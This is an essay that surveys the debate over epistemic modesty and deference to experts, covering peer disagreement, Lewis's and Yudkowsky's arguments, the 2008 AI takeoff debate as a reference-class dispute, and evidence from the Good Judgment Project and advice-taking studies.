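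These figures are too optimistic when people make the same mistakes, as they will if they have read the same books or learned from the same teachers. We can split each person's error into a part that everyone shares and a part that is their own. If r is the correlation between any two people's errors, the shared part accounts for a fraction r of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). Averaging leaves this part untouched and divides the rest by n, so the error of the average is:

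σ × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

With r = 0, the crowd's error is the same as before, which for 100 people is a tenth of one person's. With r = 0.3, it is about 0.55σ, more than half of one person's. Averaging these 100 people is then only about as accurate as averaging three independent ones, and adding a million more like them would barely help, because the error can never fall below about 0.55σ.

If your errors are like everyone else's, you should still prefer the average, since 0.55 is better than 1. But the correction matters if you dissent and make different mistakes from your peers. The pandemic researcher had an impression of 0.5 and her nine peers averaged 0.02, so equal weighting put her at about 0.07. Suppose she is as reliable as each of them, but the nine share much of their training, so that r = 0.3 among them, while her errors are unrelated to theirs. If we treat credences as noisy measurements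 and weight them by their reliability, she should give her own view about 27% of the weight, and her credence would be about 0.15, more than twice as high as under equal weighting.

Lewis recognises that opinions may not be independent, and he discounts widespread belief in God for this reason. But if we make such corrections, we must give up the rule that your own view never counts for more than one peer's. The researcher would also need good evidence that her errors are independent, and her five co-authors don't provide it, because they probably share her mistakes.

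### Does the original evidence still count?

Philosophers have debated the same question under the heading of peer disagreement. When Adam and Beatrice meet in the middle, they follow what Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, calls the Equal Weight View. Citing work from 2007, he counts Adam Elga as an explicit supporter and David Christensen as a sympathiser. Philosophers call views like theirs conciliatory, and the opposite views, on which you may sometimes keep your opinion, steadfast.

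Kelly grants that the Equal Weight View looks obvious in simple cases. If your thermometer reads 68 degrees and mine, which has been just as reliable, reads 72, it would be silly for me to trust mine because it is mine. But he thinks that opinions about complicated evidence are different. Suppose that you and I study the same evidence for a hypothesis, and I come away with a credence of 0.8 and you with 0.2. The evidence in fact strongly suggests that the hypothesis is false, so you judged it correctly and I didn't. On the Equal Weight View, we should both move to 0.5. Kelly objects that our new credences would then depend only on how we each reacted to the evidence, and not on the evidence itself. He accepts that you should become a little more confident in the hypothesis after learning my opinion, but he thinks that I should move further than you.

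He agrees that a third party who has not seen the evidence, such as Oliver, should settle on 0.5. The dispute is about whether Adam, who has examined the tree, should reason as if he were Oliver.

Kelly's objection is hard to use as advice. When two people disagree, each thinks they read the evidence correctly, so if both follow the rule that the person who read it correctly should move less, both will keep their views. Kelly is describing which belief the evidence supports, while Lewis wants a policy that does well over many cases when people can't tell which of them has made the mistake. For that purpose Lewis has the better argument. But sometimes one of them finds a slip in the calculation or an observation that the other overlooked. Both then have a reason to trust one reading over the other, which a credence of 0.8 doesn't fully convey.

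Another of Kelly's cases is more damaging to the Equal Weight View. Two peers look at evidence that supports a credence of only 0.3. Both misread it, one arriving at 0.7 and the other at 0.9, and when they meet they settle on 0.8. The Equal Weight View implies that 0.8 is now the reasonable credence for both, even though neither had a good reason for their opinion before they met and neither has given the other a good reason since. A small research group could become confident in a catastrophe, or in its absence, in the same way. As the averaging formula shows, averaging can't remove error that the peers share, and here they share most of it. Lewis would tell them to consult a wider group, but that helps only if its members don't make the same mistake.

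Kelly also thinks the Equal Weight View requires exactly one rational credence for any body of evidence. If 0.7 and 0.65 are both reasonable responses, he sees no reason why two people who hold them should revise them. Lewis's appeal to symmetry does seem to assume a single correct credence, but his appeal to accuracy does not, because the average of two reasonable estimates still does better than picking one at random.

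### Does modesty defeat itself?

According to Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, one reason the Equal Weight View is hard to believe is that not everyone believes it. Someone who followed it would have to lower her confidence in it after learning that her peers reject it. Lewis acknowledges that only a minority of epistemologists, and a minority of his more intelligent friends, support conciliatory views.

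Suppose the balance of expert opinion implies a credence of 0.3 in strong modesty. If Adam adopts that credence, he gives a weight of 0.3 to the modest answer of 0.6 and 0.7 to his own answer of 0.8, which yields 0.74. He started as a strict believer in equal weight and has become mostly steadfast. He then has to decide how far to apply his new, weaker rule to the disagreement about the rule itself, and repeating this process may never lead him to a stable rule.

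Lewis suggests that his opponents may be claiming only that people are entitled to stand firm, not that doing so would make them more accurate. Experts who cared only about accuracy might then accept modesty. But he notes that a modest person should also be modest about whether accuracy is all that matters. He then argues that many other theories also run into trouble when applied to themselves. The theories that avoid this problem, such as the view that you should ignore peers entirely, are the least plausible, since they imply that what your neighbours do with their bins gives you no reason to reconsider which day the collection is. He proposes being modest about everything except the rules for modesty.

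He calls these defences incomplete and says that a solution "remains elusive". The exemption looks arbitrary, because anyone could ask for the same exemption for their own most cherished belief. But the objection is about whether a modest person can consistently believe in modesty, and it doesn't show that averaging gives worse answers about trees or pandemics. It is therefore a strong objection to strong modesty as a universal principle, but a much weaker one to using it as a working method. Weintraub, a philosopher at Tel Aviv University, is more optimistic. She defends one of the existing replies, and thinks it also shows that the Equal Weight View requires us to suspend judgment on contentious matters less often than people assume.

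*Epistemic modesty*, a November 2017 blog post whose author arrived at the symmetry argument independently of Lewis, raises a related problem. Any method of reasoning might be flawed, so you should become a little less confident in its conclusions. But the corrected method might be flawed too, and so might the next correction. If each step removes some confidence, you could end up with hardly any beliefs. The process might stop if the corrections shrank quickly enough, but the author doubts that they can, because a single peer who strongly disagrees is supposed to be able to lower your confidence from 80% to 50%.

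### Which experts?

In practice, Lewis's rule is to find the people best placed to answer a question, adopt their answer if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. Choosing those people can require knowing a lot about the question. In the early 1940s, most experts on explosives would have denied that anyone would soon build a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said the opposite. You had to know that the question was about physics to know which group to believe.

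Lewis replies that some clues are easier to check than the physics. You could ask whether explosives experts who talked to the physicists changed their minds, or whether a third party with access to both groups had made a decision, as the American and German governments had. These are good clues in hindsight, but secrecy would have hidden them from almost everyone at the time.

He also suggests using your own judgment to work out which considerations matter and how they fit together, while deferring to experts on each one. Astronomers and early rocket scientists agreed on the acceleration space travel would require, but astronomers knew little about whether anyone could build an engine to produce it. In the pandemic example, virologists may be the right people to ask how a virus would spread, but not how often laboratories have accidents.

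This is useful advice, but following it brings back much of the object-level reasoning. Lewis acknowledges this, and worries that all these choices could let people reach whatever answer they wanted. His credence in God's existence, about 0.1, is an example. Most people believe in God, most philosophers don't, and most philosophers of religion do. Lewis largely discounts the general public because their beliefs aren't independent, and the philosophers of religion because religious people are more likely to enter that field. Both adjustments are sensible, but someone who made only one would get a very different number. The second also applies to existential risk, since people who already expect a catastrophe are more likely to spend their careers studying one.

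Lewis's reply answers the objection that modesty is impossible unless you already know the answer. You can often identify good judges of a question that you couldn't answer yourself, just as you can choose a competent surgeon without being able to operate. But the reply fails when the groups you might defer to disagree sharply and your choice between them determines the answer.

### When experts fail as a group

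Whole professions have been wrong, and Yudkowsky argues that a careful outsider can often see when this is likely. Lewis asks such outsiders, "How are you better?" Economists may have a poor record of prediction, but unless yours is better, their greater knowledge of economics still favours them. They may suffer from ideological bias, but amateurs have ideologies too. Even with a bias that amateurs don't share, experts may still be more reliable. Drug companies want favourable results whether or not their drugs work, but it is easier to get favourable results for a drug that works. And even if you can discredit one group entirely, another may deserve deference instead, such as the intelligent people outside universities who have thought hard about the subject.

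Lewis is also sceptical of decisive arguments that outsiders think the experts have missed. In a poll of 38 leading American economists, opinion was fairly evenly divided on whether the minimum wage would reduce employment for low-skilled workers, although presumably all of them knew the case against it from introductory economics, which seems conclusive. If you think you have found a new argument, you can take it to specialists, as Lewis does with his own ideas. A sceptic could even bet you that it won't change an expert's mind, with the loser paying for the expert's time to read it.

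This reply works against most claims to have outsmarted a profession, because the people who make them rarely show that they are less prone to error. Lewis's argument from the record of successful contrarians is weaker. He thinks the best of them are right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not, so even they should defer to the consensus while they investigate. He gives no count of their predictions, and a different choice of people or questions might well give a different result.

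Hanson, who helped to develop the theory of disagreement, has since moved to what he calls a mixed position. In *On Disagreement, Again*, he describes his wife waking him to say he is snoring. He is half asleep and denies it. She can be confident he is wrong because she has a specific reason to think his mind isn't working properly. Hanson now thinks people with ordinary expertise may reject a consensus only if they can identify something equally strong that impairs most people's thinking about it, such as powerful social pressure to believe one answer. A few weak clues are not enough. He also proposes testing whether you are entitled to trust yourself over people you consider biased by asking whether you reliably defer to those who seem smarter and better informed than you.

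Hanson makes a further allowance for a specialist who knows nearly as much about a topic as anyone, but has no credentials to prove it and works on something where insight doesn't quickly bring money or status. Other people who had reached her conclusions would have gained little and persuaded few, so the lack of a supporting consensus is weaker evidence against her. He thinks she should feel freer to disagree, as long as she respects base rates and tests her views as hard and as soon as she can. Many people who work on existential risk would recognise themselves in this description, although early tests are often very hard to find in their field.

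## Why reason mainly about the problem itself?

Hanson would let a little-known specialist trust her own view over the consensus if she met certain conditions. Yudkowsky would tell her to focus on studying the problem. He thinks she should give some attention to her own reliability, but investigate it as she would anything else.

Yudkowsky made this case against Hanson in 2006. The Modesty Argument, as he called it, holds that two people who still disagree after discussing their reasons should each move toward the other's estimate until they agree. Its supporters appeal to Aumann's theorem, but Yudkowsky pointed out that Aumann's ideal reasoners agree because each tries to be accurate, not because they try to agree. Five accurate maps of a city will match each other, but someone could also draw five matching maps at home with the curtains closed, and they would be useless.

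Supporters can also point out that splitting the difference lowers the average error, as it did for Adam and Beatrice. Yudkowsky accepts this but doubts that it tells Adam what to do. Suppose you are 99% sure that natural selection is true, and a creationist gives it 1%. If you are right, your squared error is 0.0001 and the creationist's is about 0.98, for an average of 0.49. If you both move to 50%, you each have a squared error of 0.25. The average falls by almost half because the creationist becomes more accurate, but your own error is 2,500 times what it was.

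The modest reply is that the creationist could say the same about you, and neither of you can be sure which one is fooling himself. Yudkowsky answered with the case of George, a customer of the telephone company Verizon. Verizon quoted him 0.002 cents per kilobyte but charged him 0.002 dollars, so 10,000 kilobytes cost him $20 instead of 20 cents. Staff at five levels of customer support told him the bill was correct. Yudkowsky did not think this should have made George doubt his arithmetic.

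Hanson asked how George could tell he was in such a case, since people often feel certain that the other side is obviously wrong. He suspected that most customers who argue with Verizon are mistaken. Another reader suggested things George could check: he might have scored well in mathematics tests, the staff were all reading from the same screen, and admitting the mistake would have obliged the company to correct many other bills. This is a good answer, but it relies on facts about the people as well as on arithmetic. George's problem was also unusually easy, because anyone can confirm in a minute that a dollar is worth a hundred cents, while nobody can check an argument about human extinction that quickly.

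### Dividing one's attention

In his 2017 book, Yudkowsky says that if he were designing a brain that he expected to have some flaws, he would have it spend most of its time thinking about the world rather than about how reliable it and other people were. It would predict how accurate each person would be, record what happened and correct its estimates. It would rarely need to ask who was the better judge of reliability. He thinks that someone who is trying to answer a question about Japan's interest rates, but spends more time on her own competence than on the rates, is focusing on the wrong thing.

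He does want people to judge themselves by the standards they apply to others. If you have made excuses for a favourite theory before, you should expect to do so again, just as you would expect it of someone else. This doesn't mean assuming that both sides of every argument are equally likely to be wrong.

Yudkowsky also defers to particular people when experience has taught him to. He once disagreed with a colleague, Anna Salamon, about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs, meaning money or effort already spent that they cannot recover. He wanted to write a careful script for the leaders of local LessWrong groups, while Salamon wanted to find some volunteers, improvise a session and see what happened. She still disagreed after hearing his reasons, but he went ahead. The script took a couple of months to write, and it failed miserably when an experienced group leader tried it.

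Yudkowsky already knew that Salamon was often right, but he was surprised that she had been right after hearing his reasons, on an occasion when he had seemed, by his usual ways of judging, to be thinking more clearly. He concluded that he was no better than she was at judging who was thinking more clearly, and he became reluctant to disagree with her once she had heard him out. Similarly, he doubts that studying "oracle" AI, which would only answer questions, is useful, but he reconsiders from time to time because Bostrom knows about his doubts and still thinks such study might be important.

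Yudkowsky argues that the usual advice about deference would not have helped with the script. Only two people were involved, so there was no majority to follow, and outsiders would have thought that he had the better record of teaching rationality. One reader objected that a modest person would have trusted neither of them and would have looked for an experienced teacher. Another reader believed that one of the founders of the Center for Applied Rationality, the training organisation that Salamon went on to head, had a doctorate in mathematics or science education. A working teacher might have saved Yudkowsky two months by telling him to try out a lesson before polishing it. This is also a single case, and we can't infer from the failure of his script how Salamon's session would have gone.

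### Rule M

Defenders of modesty have rarely stated it as a precise rule, so Yudkowsky wrote one for them and called it Rule M. It applies to broad classes of people, such as everyone who thinks their way of forming beliefs is better than average. That class includes a man who relies entirely on the Bible and a woman who has studied probability theory and practised using it. If people in the class are quite unreliable on average, and most of them think they are exceptions, then under Rule M each member should estimate their own reliability as the class average and ignore everything that distinguishes them from the others.

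If B is the fact that you belong to the class and D is everything else you know about yourself, Rule M replaces P(reliable | B and D) with P(reliable | B). Yudkowsky objects that probability theory requires you to use all the evidence you have, including D.

For example, Yudkowsky's *Hero Licensing* (2017), a dialogue that accompanies the book, cites a study in which 88% of participants were systematically overconfident and 12% were not. The character who represents him says that he once took a ten-question test, giving for each question a range that he was 90% sure contained the correct answer. Exactly one correct answer fell outside its range. A person whose ranges contain the correct answer 90% of the time has about a 39% chance of this result, while an overconfident person whose ranges contain it only 70% of the time has about a 12% chance. If these were the only two kinds of people,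 and he began with a 12% chance of being the first kind, the test should raise that chance to about 30%. Under Rule M it would stay at 12%, because overconfident people can also say that they have tested themselves, even though saying this is easier than passing the test.

Rule M also has some absurd consequences. Imagine the first machine that is far more intelligent than any human. Nearly everyone who has ever believed themselves to have superhuman intelligence was mentally ill, so by Rule M the machine should conclude that it is a patient in a psychiatric hospital. It remembers how engineers built it, but patients have remarkable memories of their own. Similarly, people who are dreaming usually think they are awake. If a third of the moments when people believe they are awake occur in dreams, you should be only 67% sure that you are awake now. Yudkowsky replies that you can know you are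 awake even though a dreamer couldn't know that he was dreaming. (One reader said he had once made this argument in a dream.)

A defender of modesty once suggested to Yudkowsky that we should think of our brains as receivers that produce opinions, with no reason to assume our own is better than anyone else's. Yudkowsky asked why the man didn't believe in God, then, since most people's receivers produce that belief. The man said "just no", and Yudkowsky asked why he couldn't say "just no" himself about a disputed question in physics.

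Without Rule M, the worry goes, any crackpot could claim to be an exception. Yudkowsky doubts that a rule stated in words can prevent this, since a determined crackpot will reject modesty too. He compares the problem to a programmers' saying that nobody will ever invent a language in which it is difficult to write bad code.

These objections refute Rule M, but hardly anyone seems to hold it. One reader of the book pointed out that supporters of modesty recommend it only for certain people and certain kinds of question. Lewis adjusts for training, available evidence and bias, so he uses much more than one general fact about each person. The cases of the machine and the dreamer are not much of a problem for him either, because the machine could prove its abilities to other people and your peers do not dispute that you are awake. The case of God is harder for him, and he accepts much of the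 consequence by giving God's existence a credence of about 0.1.

But selective modesty also has a drawback, because anyone who decides when to be modest relies on their own judgment to do so, which is the freedom that Yudkowsky claims for himself. The remaining dispute is over which evidence about reliability they may use, and in particular whether someone's answer to the disputed question counts. One reader argued to Lewis that if an equally intelligent person denied an obvious truth, you would surely trust them less, both on that question and on others. Lewis replied that a crackpot who thinks he has refuted a well-known theorem could use the same reasoning to conclude that all mathematicians are fools. Lewis would rather lose some confidence in the reasons that led him to disagree. That policy is sensible when the question is contentious, but it would have been a bad one for George.

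### When can an outsider know better?

Anyone who sometimes trusts themselves over the experts needs a way to tell when they should. Yudkowsky's book proposes asking whether anybody would gain by correcting the experts' mistake.

The mother who planned to bet against Google's shares should suspect a flaw in her reasoning, however convincing it seems. If the shares were obviously overpriced, professional investors could make money by selling them, and would keep selling until the price fell. A few capable investors are enough for this, even if most of the others are fools. But someone who knows better than a hospital's doctors can't earn millions by saving more patients, so a bad medical practice can survive for years, even when many people know it is bad.

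The same obstacle can prevent the outsider from profiting. Yudkowsky thinks that someone who knows a better way to do something will be unable to make money from it 99 times out of 100. The theory is mostly about when you can know better, which may be enough for personal problems. For example, when an ordinary treatment for winter depression was not enough, he could install some 130 light bulbs at home without persuading a doctor.

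The theory could easily become an excuse for dismissing any expert, which Yudkowsky warns against. Someone who finds every institution broken has learned nothing about any of them. He discusses American infants who suffered liver damage from the formula that hospitals fed them intravenously, while the law prevented the sale of a safer product across state lines. Some parents drove for hours every month to buy the safer product in Boston, which isn't what we would expect if, as a cynic might say, the infants kept dying because their parents didn't care enough to demand a change.

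He also gives rough limits on how often people should expect to succeed. He thinks most people will have between zero and two opportunities in their lives to improve substantially on what their civilization knows, and that each will take years of work. He considers anyone who expects to make more than ten major discoveries a crackpot. About once a year, people may be able to combine existing unorthodox ideas into a better solution to a problem of their own. They can take sides in disputes among experts much more often, because that is easier, just as picking the likely winner of a fifty-kilometre race is easier than winning it.

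The book's main example of picking a winner concerns the Bank of Japan. Reading economists such as Scott Sumner convinced Yudkowsky that the bank was creating too little money and that this was costing Japan trillions of dollars. The bank's officials had little to gain personally from changing course, and an outsider who knew better could not profit by correcting them. In 2013 the bank got new leaders, who created far more money. According to the book, real growth then reached 2.3%, "where the previous trend was for falling RGDP" (real gross domestic product).

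Japan's national accounts are evidence against this summary. Output was already growing before the change, by about 4% in 2010, as the country recovered from the financial crisis, and by more than 1% in 2012. From 2014 to 2019 it grew by less than 1% a year on average. The new policy may still have been better than the old one, since unemployment fell and two increases in sales tax probably held back growth. But the sudden recovery that seemed to prove Yudkowsky right did not happen. Sumner draws a more modest conclusion from his work. Lewis quotes him as saying that economists like him should argue for their own models, but if they became dictators they should adopt the policy that most economists favour.

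Yudkowsky also applies the theory to his own institute. He told researchers in Europe that MIRI could do work that universities discourage, because its money came from individual donors and its staff did not need to publish constantly. One reader replied that other experts in the field judge an academic's grant application, whereas donors can judge an institute only superficially. Both points seem right. An institute that escapes a bad incentive can also escape a useful check, and we can't tell from the theory which effect is larger.

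### Can a good argument replace credentials?

Outsiders can take sides among experts only if they can follow the arguments. Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) explains why he thinks arguments should then count for more than credentials. In his first example, a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who has psychotic episodes each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving a reason. A listener called Arthur reasonably gives the geologist's claim a 90% probability and the boy's 10%. In the second example, Arthur can judge the arguments themselves, because two other people make surprising claims about physics and explain them, one with a detailed argument and references, the other with several leaps of faith.

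We trust the geologist because geologists usually have good reasons for what they say about rocks. If Arthur could see all the reasons on both sides and judge them correctly, it would no longer matter who gave them. In probability theory, one fact screens off another if, once you know the first, learning the second doesn't change your estimate. Yudkowsky thinks that arguments screen off authority in this way, but not the reverse, since a listener who knows that the speaker is a geologist can still learn from her reasons.

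This depends on Arthur being able to assess the whole argument, which few people can do outside their own field. If he can check only eight of its ten steps, he still needs to know whether to trust its author on the other two. He also needs to know what the author left out. The pandemic researchers might explain every step of their case clearly but not mention an experiment that undermines it. A virologist would know about the experiment, so her opinion would still be evidence even after Arthur had read their whole case.

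Carl Shulman described a partial remedy, which is to find out whether the people who disagree with you claim to know something you don't. His example was the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality. Its opponents in physics don't claim to have secret or obscure arguments against it, and each side mostly knows the other's case. An outsider who favours it therefore has less reason to fear that an argument she hasn't heard would change her mind. Shulman thought Yudkowsky had done this work for quantum mechanics, but hadn't seen him do anything similar for nutrition.

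### Choosing the comparison

Meta-level arguments also have gaps, and the largest is often the choice of reference class. In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated AI "takeoff", the period in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. They reached very different conclusions, largely because they compared AI with different things.

Hanson compared it with past changes that accelerated economic growth. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, about every 1,000 years after they began farming, and about every 15 years after the industrial revolution. Growth thus sped up about 250-fold and then about 67-fold, and another jump of similar size would make the economy double every few weeks or months. But no single farm or factory had ever outgrown the rest of the world, so Hanson expected many firms and countries to share in the growth.

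Yudkowsky compared AI to the appearance of human intelligence, after which one species began to transform the planet much faster than natural selection ever had. He also thought an AI able to improve its own design would be a new kind of cause, for which the history of farms and factories was a poor guide. In his view, a single project might get far ahead before others could respond.

Hanson's reference class contained only two jumps in growth, and Yudkowsky's contained little more than one example. These are too few cases for an average to be informative. The main question was whether AI is more like a new industry or a new kind of brain, and answering it requires a theory of how AI works.

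Yudkowsky's theory was incomplete too. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody in the early or mid-2000s could reasonably have been very confident of a fast takeoff, because supporters had not yet answered many possible arguments for a slow one. When others published such arguments, some readers changed their minds, though the post doesn't claim that there is now a consensus against fast takeoff. Those unanswered arguments were a reason to be less certain of Yudkowsky's conclusion, but they don't show that Hanson had chosen the right reference class.

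In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky writes that the outside view fails in new situations where different causes are at work. A reviewer at the blog Bayesian Investor (2017) thinks he goes too far, and prefers the advice of Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting. Tetlock says that no event is completely unique, and that the best forecasters look for comparisons even when an event seems unique, then balance them against a more detailed analysis. On takeoff, such a forecaster would have used both Hanson's comparison and Yudkowsky's, and taken the difference between them as a sign of how little either could establish.

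In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo complained that "outside view" had many meanings and proposed that people stop using the term and name their method instead. Hanson, for example, could have said that he was extrapolating from two earlier jumps in growth. That sounds less authoritative than "the outside view", but an opponent would know exactly what to examine.

### The fan fiction estimate

*Hero Licensing* is mostly about a dispute of this kind. It takes place in 2010, when a character called Eliezer has begun to write *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction novel. A masked stranger from 2014 tells him, among other things, that it will have more reviews than any of the 500,000 other Harry Potter stories on a popular website, and that some readers will call it the best book they have ever read. Eliezer says he would have given a success on this scale about a 10% chance. A sceptic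 called Pat Modesto is astonished and thinks 0.1% would be generous.

Pat starts from the 500,000 stories and discards 90% of them as bad and 90% of the rest as uninspired, which leaves 5,000 serious competitors. He assumes Eliezer can reach the top tenth of these, which gives Eliezer a 1 in 500 chance of being first. Pat lowers this to about 1 in 1,000 to account for better stories on other sites. Eliezer uses none of these figures and instead considers what previous authors got wrong, whether he can keep up his enthusiasm and speed, and whether he can write the book he has in mind. He then estimates his probability of success by imagining bets. He would happily bet on success at 20 to 1, and would start to feel nervous about betting against it at 4 to 1. The geometric mean of these odds is about 9 to 1, or a probability of 10%.

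Pat then tries using Eliezer's own considerations. He gives Eliezer an 80% chance of staying enthusiastic, 50% of writing fast enough, 25% of producing the story he imagines and 50% of learning what he needs to learn. These multiply to 5%, before Pat has considered how readers will react. Eliezer objects that the factors are not independent, since an enthusiastic writer is more likely to write quickly, and that a project can often recover when one thing goes wrong. He adds that anyone can make a probability as low as they like by listing more conditions. These objections are good, but Pat's 5% is also fifty times his first estimate, so even a sceptic's answer depends heavily on his method.

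Yudkowsky calls Pat's demand for past achievements a request to see a "hero license", meaning proof that someone already has enough status to attempt something ambitious. This is partly unfair to Pat, because earlier stories are evidence of how well someone writes, regardless of the writer's status, and a publisher would ask about them too. Pat also asks whether Eliezer has shown his plans to any successful writers of such fiction, and he has not.

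The larger difficulty is that Yudkowsky wrote most of the dialogue in 2014 and revised it in 2017, when he knew the novel had succeeded. If two people had recorded estimates of 10% and 0.1% in advance, the success would favour the first by 100 to 1, but nobody did. The stranger admits that the real Yudkowsky did not think in these terms in 2010, and that he would have worried about hindsight if he had worked out the figure later. Yudkowsky also chose this project as his example because it had done so well. A fair test would take every project to which he would have given a 10% chance and check whether about one in ten succeeded.

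### Status as a motive

Yudkowsky suspects that modesty is popular partly for emotional reasons. He raises this only after arguing against modesty directly, since a belief may be true even if people hold it for bad reasons. He describes "anxious underconfidence", an excessive fear of trying something and failing, and an urge to put down people who claim more status than they seem to have. He thinks this urge is why the European researchers took his remarks about MIRI's incentives as a claim to be better than academics.

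This hypothesis about motives is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mostly from his own conversations. He says that about 90% of his recent in-person advice has been to be less underconfident, but people who go to him for advice may be unusually anxious. The reviewer at Bayesian Investor recognised the first feeling from experience and found the second harder to detect. *Inadequate Equilibria* suggests other causes of underconfidence, for example that people who do nothing rarely get the blame. Cowen and Hanson explain immodesty by self-deception. Each side can explain why the other would hold its view even if that view were false, so these explanations don't show which side is right.

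### Lewis's two claims

In a discussion of his essay, Lewis said that Yudkowsky's position requires two claims. The first is that in a reasonable number of subjects, the apparent experts have such poor incentives to find the truth that a careful outsider could do better. The second is that outsiders can reliably identify these subjects. The theory of incentives mainly supports the first claim, and someone could accept that claim and still do badly by acting on it.

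Suppose that experts are wrong in 10 out of 100 disputes. An outsider has a method that detects 8 of these 10 mistakes but also raises a false alarm in 18 of the 90 disputes where the experts are right. She will disagree with the experts 26 times and be right in 8 of those cases, or about 31%. That is about three times the 10% she would get by disagreeing at random, but she is still wrong most of the time. To be right more often than not, she would need fewer than 8 false alarms.

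This is roughly where Lewis places the best contrarians. He compares them to venture capitalists, because most of their bets fail but their occasional successes can be very valuable. Some of them may not have even this much skill. If 1,000 people each make three unorthodox claims, and each claim has an independent 10% chance of being true, on average one person will be right all three times by luck.

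Lewis would accept a good enough record as proof of the second claim, but he sees one big success for Yudkowsky and the LessWrong community, on AI, and little else. He also says that specialists in subjects such as free will and animal consciousness find the community's answers unsophisticated. One reader had spoken to physicists and come away with a different impression, and another doubted that sophistication has much to do with truth. Shulman credited Yudkowsky with several striking successes but thought he tended to assume that institutions were more dysfunctional than they are. Many of the disputed questions are philosophical and may never have an agreed answer, so they cannot provide the record that Lewis wants.

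## Does attention to your own reliability improve judgment?

Philosophical disputes may never produce the record that Lewis wants, but questions about politics and economics often have clear answers within months. Researchers can use these questions to test whether people who attend to their own reliability predict better. Attending to your reliability can mean at least three things: learning to match your confidence to your success rate, starting from the base rate (how often something has happened in similar cases), and giving weight to other people's estimates. These habits are separate, since a weather forecaster can be well calibrated without consulting a colleague.

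The largest experiments took place between 2011 and 2015, when IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored a forecasting tournament among five university-based teams. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of one team, the Good Judgment Project. Its volunteers, who all had at least a bachelor's degree, estimated the probability of events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 of them to receive about 45 minutes of training in probability, a similar session on imagining different scenarios, or no training.

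The probability training taught people to look for reference classes, average estimates from polls, models and experts, extrapolate trends, and watch for traps such as overconfidence. It therefore combined all three habits, and much of it consisted of specific steps. That was probably wise, because in earlier experiments simply telling people about their biases did little to correct them.

### What an hour of training achieved

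The project measured accuracy with the Brier score. On a question with two possible outcomes, you take the probability you gave to each outcome, subtract 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, square the two differences and add them. A forecaster who gave an event 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens. If it doesn't, she scores (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.5. On average, a forecaster does best by stating her real credence rather than exaggerating or hedging.

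In the first year, people without training averaged 0.42 and people with probability training averaged 0.38, an improvement of about 10% (lower scores are better). In the next three years, training of an hour or less improved scores by 12%, 6% and 7%, in comparisons of roughly 200 to 400 people each. The effect is reliable but small. Someone who gives 54% every day to the outcome that eventually happens scores about 0.42, and someone who gives it 56% scores about 0.38. This gap is much smaller than the one Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) describe in *Superforecasting*, where they tell managers that a company whose judgment calls are right three times in five will steadily pull ahead of a rival that is right two times in five.

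The training also reduced overconfidence without eliminating it. When forecasters said soon after a question opened that an outcome was certain, they were right only about 70% of the time. Mellers and colleagues attributed this to people not returning to update their forecasts.

Calibration is one part of the Brier score. Another part, resolution, measures how well a forecaster separates events that will happen from those that won't. The forecaster who says 0.3 every morning has perfect calibration but no resolution. The project put the top 2% of its first-year forecasters, the "superforecasters", into elite teams for the second year. They beat everyone else on both measures, and much of their lead came from resolution. They also averaged 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. This fits Yudkowsky's advice to spend most of one's time on the problem. But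 the project had selected these people for their past success, so we can't tell how much the extra work contributed.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used to explain a forecast. Forecasts explained with comparison classes were the most accurate, with an average error of 0.17 on a scale that adjusts for the difficulty of the question, against 0.37 when the forecaster ticked nothing. Forecasts explained with "other perspectives" averaged 0.63, worse than nearly all the rest. These are only correlations, because forecasters chose when to use each principle and may look for other perspectives mainly when they are stuck. The project aimed to win the tournament and never tested the principles one at a time.

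A general willingness to doubt oneself seems to have mattered less than having a method. Mellers and colleagues say that better forecasters were more open-minded. But over the four years, a questionnaire about willingness to consider contrary views did not reliably predict forecasters' accuracy, while tests of cognitive ability did.

### Seeing other people's forecasts

The project also varied how much forecasters knew about each other. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see how other people's forecasts were distributed, and some worked in teams that discussed the questions online. These are their average Brier scores in the first year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

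| | First week, untrained | First week, probability training | Last week, untrained | Last week, probability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Saw others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Team | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

By the last week, being in a team had helped untrained people much more than training had helped those who worked alone. But team members exchanged news articles and criticised each other's reasons, so they did a lot of object-level work together. People who saw only the numbers were closer to practising deference. They gained too, though the untrained among them gained very little.

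Psychologists have studied the same choice on a smaller scale. They ask someone to estimate a quantity, show them an adviser's estimate and let them revise. If you date a battle to 1500, hear that your adviser said 1600 and settle on 1530, you have given the advice a weight of 30%. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured these weights in three studies and found that people gave advice less weight than their own opinion. People also formed a view of an adviser quickly, and advisers seemed to lose a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

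Later experiments had similar results. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey et al., 2023) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good.

Giving advice less than 50% weight can be right, because some advisers know less than you do. Schultze and Chen (2025), in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, designed a task in which the correct weight is known. The participant and the adviser each see several noisy measurements of an unknown value, and if both see the same number of measurements, the best weight is exactly 50%. German and Chinese participants both gave the advice too little weight, but the Chinese participants gave it more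 because they were more willing to average the adviser's estimate with their own.

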